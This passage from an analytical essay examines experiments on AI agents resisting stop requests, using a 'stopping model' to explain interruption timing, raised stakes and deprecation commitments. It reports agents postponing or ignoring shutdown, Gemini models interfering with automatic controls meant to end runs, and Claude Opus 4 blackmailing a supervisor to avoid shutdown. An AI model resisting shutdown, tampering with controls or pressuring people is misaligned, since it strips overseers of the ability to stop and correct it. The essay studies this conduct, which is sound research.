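A stopping model would lead us to expect the second and third reasons, since both refer to what the agent would lose by stopping. Together they account for about a quarter to a third of non-compliant replies. Suspicion is different, because an agent that thinks a request is fake may be willing to obey a real one.

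Some of the apparent resistance looks like a mistake. A plain "stop now" produced the most non-compliance on SWE-chat, at 2.7%, and nearly all of it came from Qwen. In almost half of these cases, the agent agreed to stop and asked for no extra time, but used the command for postponing.

Agents can misread a request to stop as a reason to hurry if the request mentions a resource that is running out. Kimi wrote that it needed "to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget" after a message told it to stop because its budget was almost gone. Developers could avoid this by leaving the resource out of the request or by saying that the work no longer matters.

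These labels describe what agents wrote, which may not explain why they acted as they did. More than half of the non-compliant replies on SWE-bench gave no reason, and Biyani and colleagues do not treat the labels as evidence of motives.

### Does it matter when the request comes?

If the stopping model is right, an agent that wants to complete its task should resist being stopped most strongly just before it finishes, because a job's index rises as the job nears completion, as in the earlier scheduling example. Its resistance should then fall sharply once the job is done, because it has no further reason to keep running.

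The next table shows how often models failed to comply at different points in a recording.

| Tests | Near the start | Around the middle | Near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Terminal-Bench | 4.0% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| SWE-chat | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| SWE-bench, no verification | 2.3% | 8.2% | 10.0% |
| Terminal-Bench, no verification | 14.8% | 16.9% | 22.9% |

(For the two benchmarks, the columns are the first tenth of the recording, the tenth just after halfway and the last tenth. For SWE-chat they cover wider ranges, and the researchers made no interruptions in the first or last tenth. The rows without verification also count replies that ignored the request.)

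With verification, resistance rises late on SWE-bench, though unevenly, peaks midway on Terminal-Bench and hardly changes on SWE-chat. Each of these curves averages over models that behave very differently. On SWE-bench there were only 167 non-compliant replies in 21,000 tests, and 108 of them came from DeepSeek. Its rate rose from 1.6% to 6.1%, so the late rise is largely due to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's rate was also higher near the end than near the start on Terminal-Bench (8.7% compared with 1.0%) and on SWE-chat (3.0% compared with 1.1%). Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6% to 2.9%.

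Qwen's decline mostly reflects a fall in replies that called the request suspicious, and has little to do with the value of its work. Across all models on Terminal-Bench, such replies fell from 2.8% of tests in the first tenth of the recording to 0.3% in the last. Without them, non-compliance rises from 1.1% at the start to about 3.5% just after halfway and then falls to 1.6%. Removing these replies makes the peak in the middle sharper, so suspicion can't explain it.

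But a stopping model can explain it, because the position of the interruption is not the same as the amount of work completed. Suppose every task pays 10 on completion and γ is 0.9. Half the recordings finish the work after ten steps, and the other half finish after six and spend the last four on checks that earn nothing.

| Steps completed | Value of continuing, ten-step task | Value of continuing, six-step task | Average |
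|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 9.0 | 0 | 4.5 |

Every agent here is hardest to stop just before it finishes, but the average difficulty of stopping them peaks midway. With other mixtures of tasks, the average could rise until the end or stay nearly flat. The stopping model is therefore compatible with all three observed patterns, so none of them is strong evidence for it.

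The agents' stated reasons hint that something like this happens. On Terminal-Bench, agents most often said they were nearly finished just after the middle of the recording, in 0.7% of tests, and almost never in the last tenth. On SWE-bench, they gave this reason only in the second part of the recording, most often between 80% and 90% of the way through. But the numbers are small, and an agent can say it is nearly finished even if that is not its motive.

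Other explanations also fit. An agent may postpone a shutdown near the end because it thinks the user would want the finished work, and by then the delay is short. It may also just be continuing the pattern of a long recording by producing the next step. In the tests without verification, resistance on Terminal-Bench was highest in the later part of the recordings, and Qwen's rate rose from 35.5% to 60%, the opposite of its behaviour when it could verify. The midway peak is therefore not a fixed feature of those tasks, though these figures rest on only about 30 replies per model at each point.

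A better test would interrupt agents at known distances from completion, for example with one, three or five of ten equal subtasks left. It could also include agents that have finished the task, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda did. A stopping model predicts that resistance to stopping rises steadily as the agent nears completion and drops suddenly once the task is done, whereas resistance due to a habit of continuing would not disappear so abruptly.

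### Raising the stakes

If a task is worth more, V is higher and an agent should give up more to avoid being stopped. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) varied the stakes in seven simulated workplace tasks. Each task had an approved procedure and a shortcut that normally broke the rules. In two of them, an automatic control was about to end a training run or retire the machine that held the agent's work, and the shortcut was to interfere with that control. The other five involved, for example, budgets and computing quotas.

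Ten models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 for none. The researchers changed one condition at a time:

| Change | Effect on the shortcut rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Success described as critical | 0.0 |
| Existential framing added as well | −0.5 |
| Rules made vague | +4.8 |
| Shortcut permitted | +6.2 |
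| Approved procedure blocked | +15.7 |
| Permitted shortcut made useless for the task | −7.6 |

The first row probably doesn't count against the stopping model, although it appears to. As in Thornley's set-up, the stakes matter only to the extent that interfering improves the agent's chances. When the approved procedure was available, models completed the task 98.9% of the time, so the shortcut could hardly improve their chances. The stakes should matter more when the approved procedure is blocked, but Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did not combine those two conditions.

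The last two rows agree better with the model. Blocking the approved procedure raised the number of shortcuts from 4 to 37 in 210 runs. When the shortcut was allowed but no longer useful, agents almost never took it. In most of the cases the researchers confirmed on review, the agent had tried the approved procedure first, which suggests it took the shortcut only after getting stuck.

In a small follow-up, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the approved procedure was blocked. A reminder of the policy reduced this to 4, and so did an approved way to report that they were stuck. The reporting option could be interpreted as a higher M, because it lets the agent stop with the task unfinished and still have done what was asked. But the reminder worked equally well without offering the agent anything, so the follow-up can't separate the value of an acceptable exit from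 the effect of a clear rule.

These tasks differ from shutdown in that a training run or a machine stops, while the model itself would keep operating. They are therefore more a test of whether models protect their work than of whether they protect themselves.

### What models expect to happen afterwards

The requests in ShutdownMod included a reason to stop but no promise about what would happen next. A few other experiments varied what the agent was told would happen next. Thorstad reports that Rajamanoharan and Nanda told models they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, and that the models still did not resist. Clear instructions alone had already brought resistance to zero, so the experiment could not have shown whether the prospect of being wiped reduces it. The result shows only that this prospect was not bad enough to outweigh the instructions, not that the models had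 no wish to survive.

In a 2025 experiment by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. A commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post quotes another version in which most models still resorted to blackmail, even though they had no explicit goal and learned that their replacement would have exactly the same goals as they did.

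If an agent cares only about its goals, a successor that shares them should make shutdown nearly as good as staying on. The gap V − M would then be close to zero, so an unfinished task does not easily explain this result. But some models doubted the promise of such a successor, and one wrote that it "cannot be verified". Others reasoned that their shutdown must be bad for the company. Lynch and colleagues suspected a combination of self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the set-up. Compensation works only if the agent believes it will be provided, and a fictional email is weak evidence of that.

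Developers can also change what happens to retired models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. It will also interview each model before retirement and record its preferences, though it does not promise to act on them. It made these commitments partly for safety. In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 had argued for its continued existence, especially when its replacement would not share its values, and it sometimes misbehaved when it had no ethical way to object.

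Anthropic has since gone further for one model. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Opus 3 retired on January 5, 2026 but remains available to paying users. In its retirement interview, the model asked for somewhere to share its reflections, and Anthropic gave it a weekly newsletter for at least three months. Anthropic makes no such promise for other models. On its *Model deprecations* page, it says only that it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

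In a stopping model, keeping an agent's weights raises M, as the temporary pause did in an earlier example, by an amount that depends on how likely the agent is to return and how soon. Suppose an agent expects to return after 100 steps with probability ½, and γ is 0.99. Being off is then worth ½ × 0.99¹⁰⁰ × V, or about 0.18 V, so more than four fifths of the gap between running and being off remains. A promise to restart the agent on a fixed date would raise M more than a promise to keep it in storage.

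Anthropic's commitments concern the retirement of a model, whereas most of the experiments, including the quiz and ShutdownMod, interrupt a single task. Saving the model's weights doesn't help an agent whose only goal is to finish fixing a bug. The equivalent for that agent would be to save its work and let it, or another agent, finish later.

Anthropic reports no test of whether its commitments change how models behave when they face shutdown. Claude Sonnet 3.6 expressed mostly neutral feelings about retirement in a pilot interview, and Opus 3 said it was at peace with its own. Neither interview had a comparison group without the commitments. Interviews also don't measure what a model would do to avoid being stopped.

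A small change to ShutdownMod could provide such a comparison. Half the requests could end by stating that the operator has saved the agent's work and will resume it the next day, and half by stating that nobody will resume it. If the agent weighs V against M, it should resist the first group less, particularly when it can verify both the request and the promise. Most current models already stop more than 90% of the time, so the test would need models or conditions in which resistance is common enough for a difference to show.
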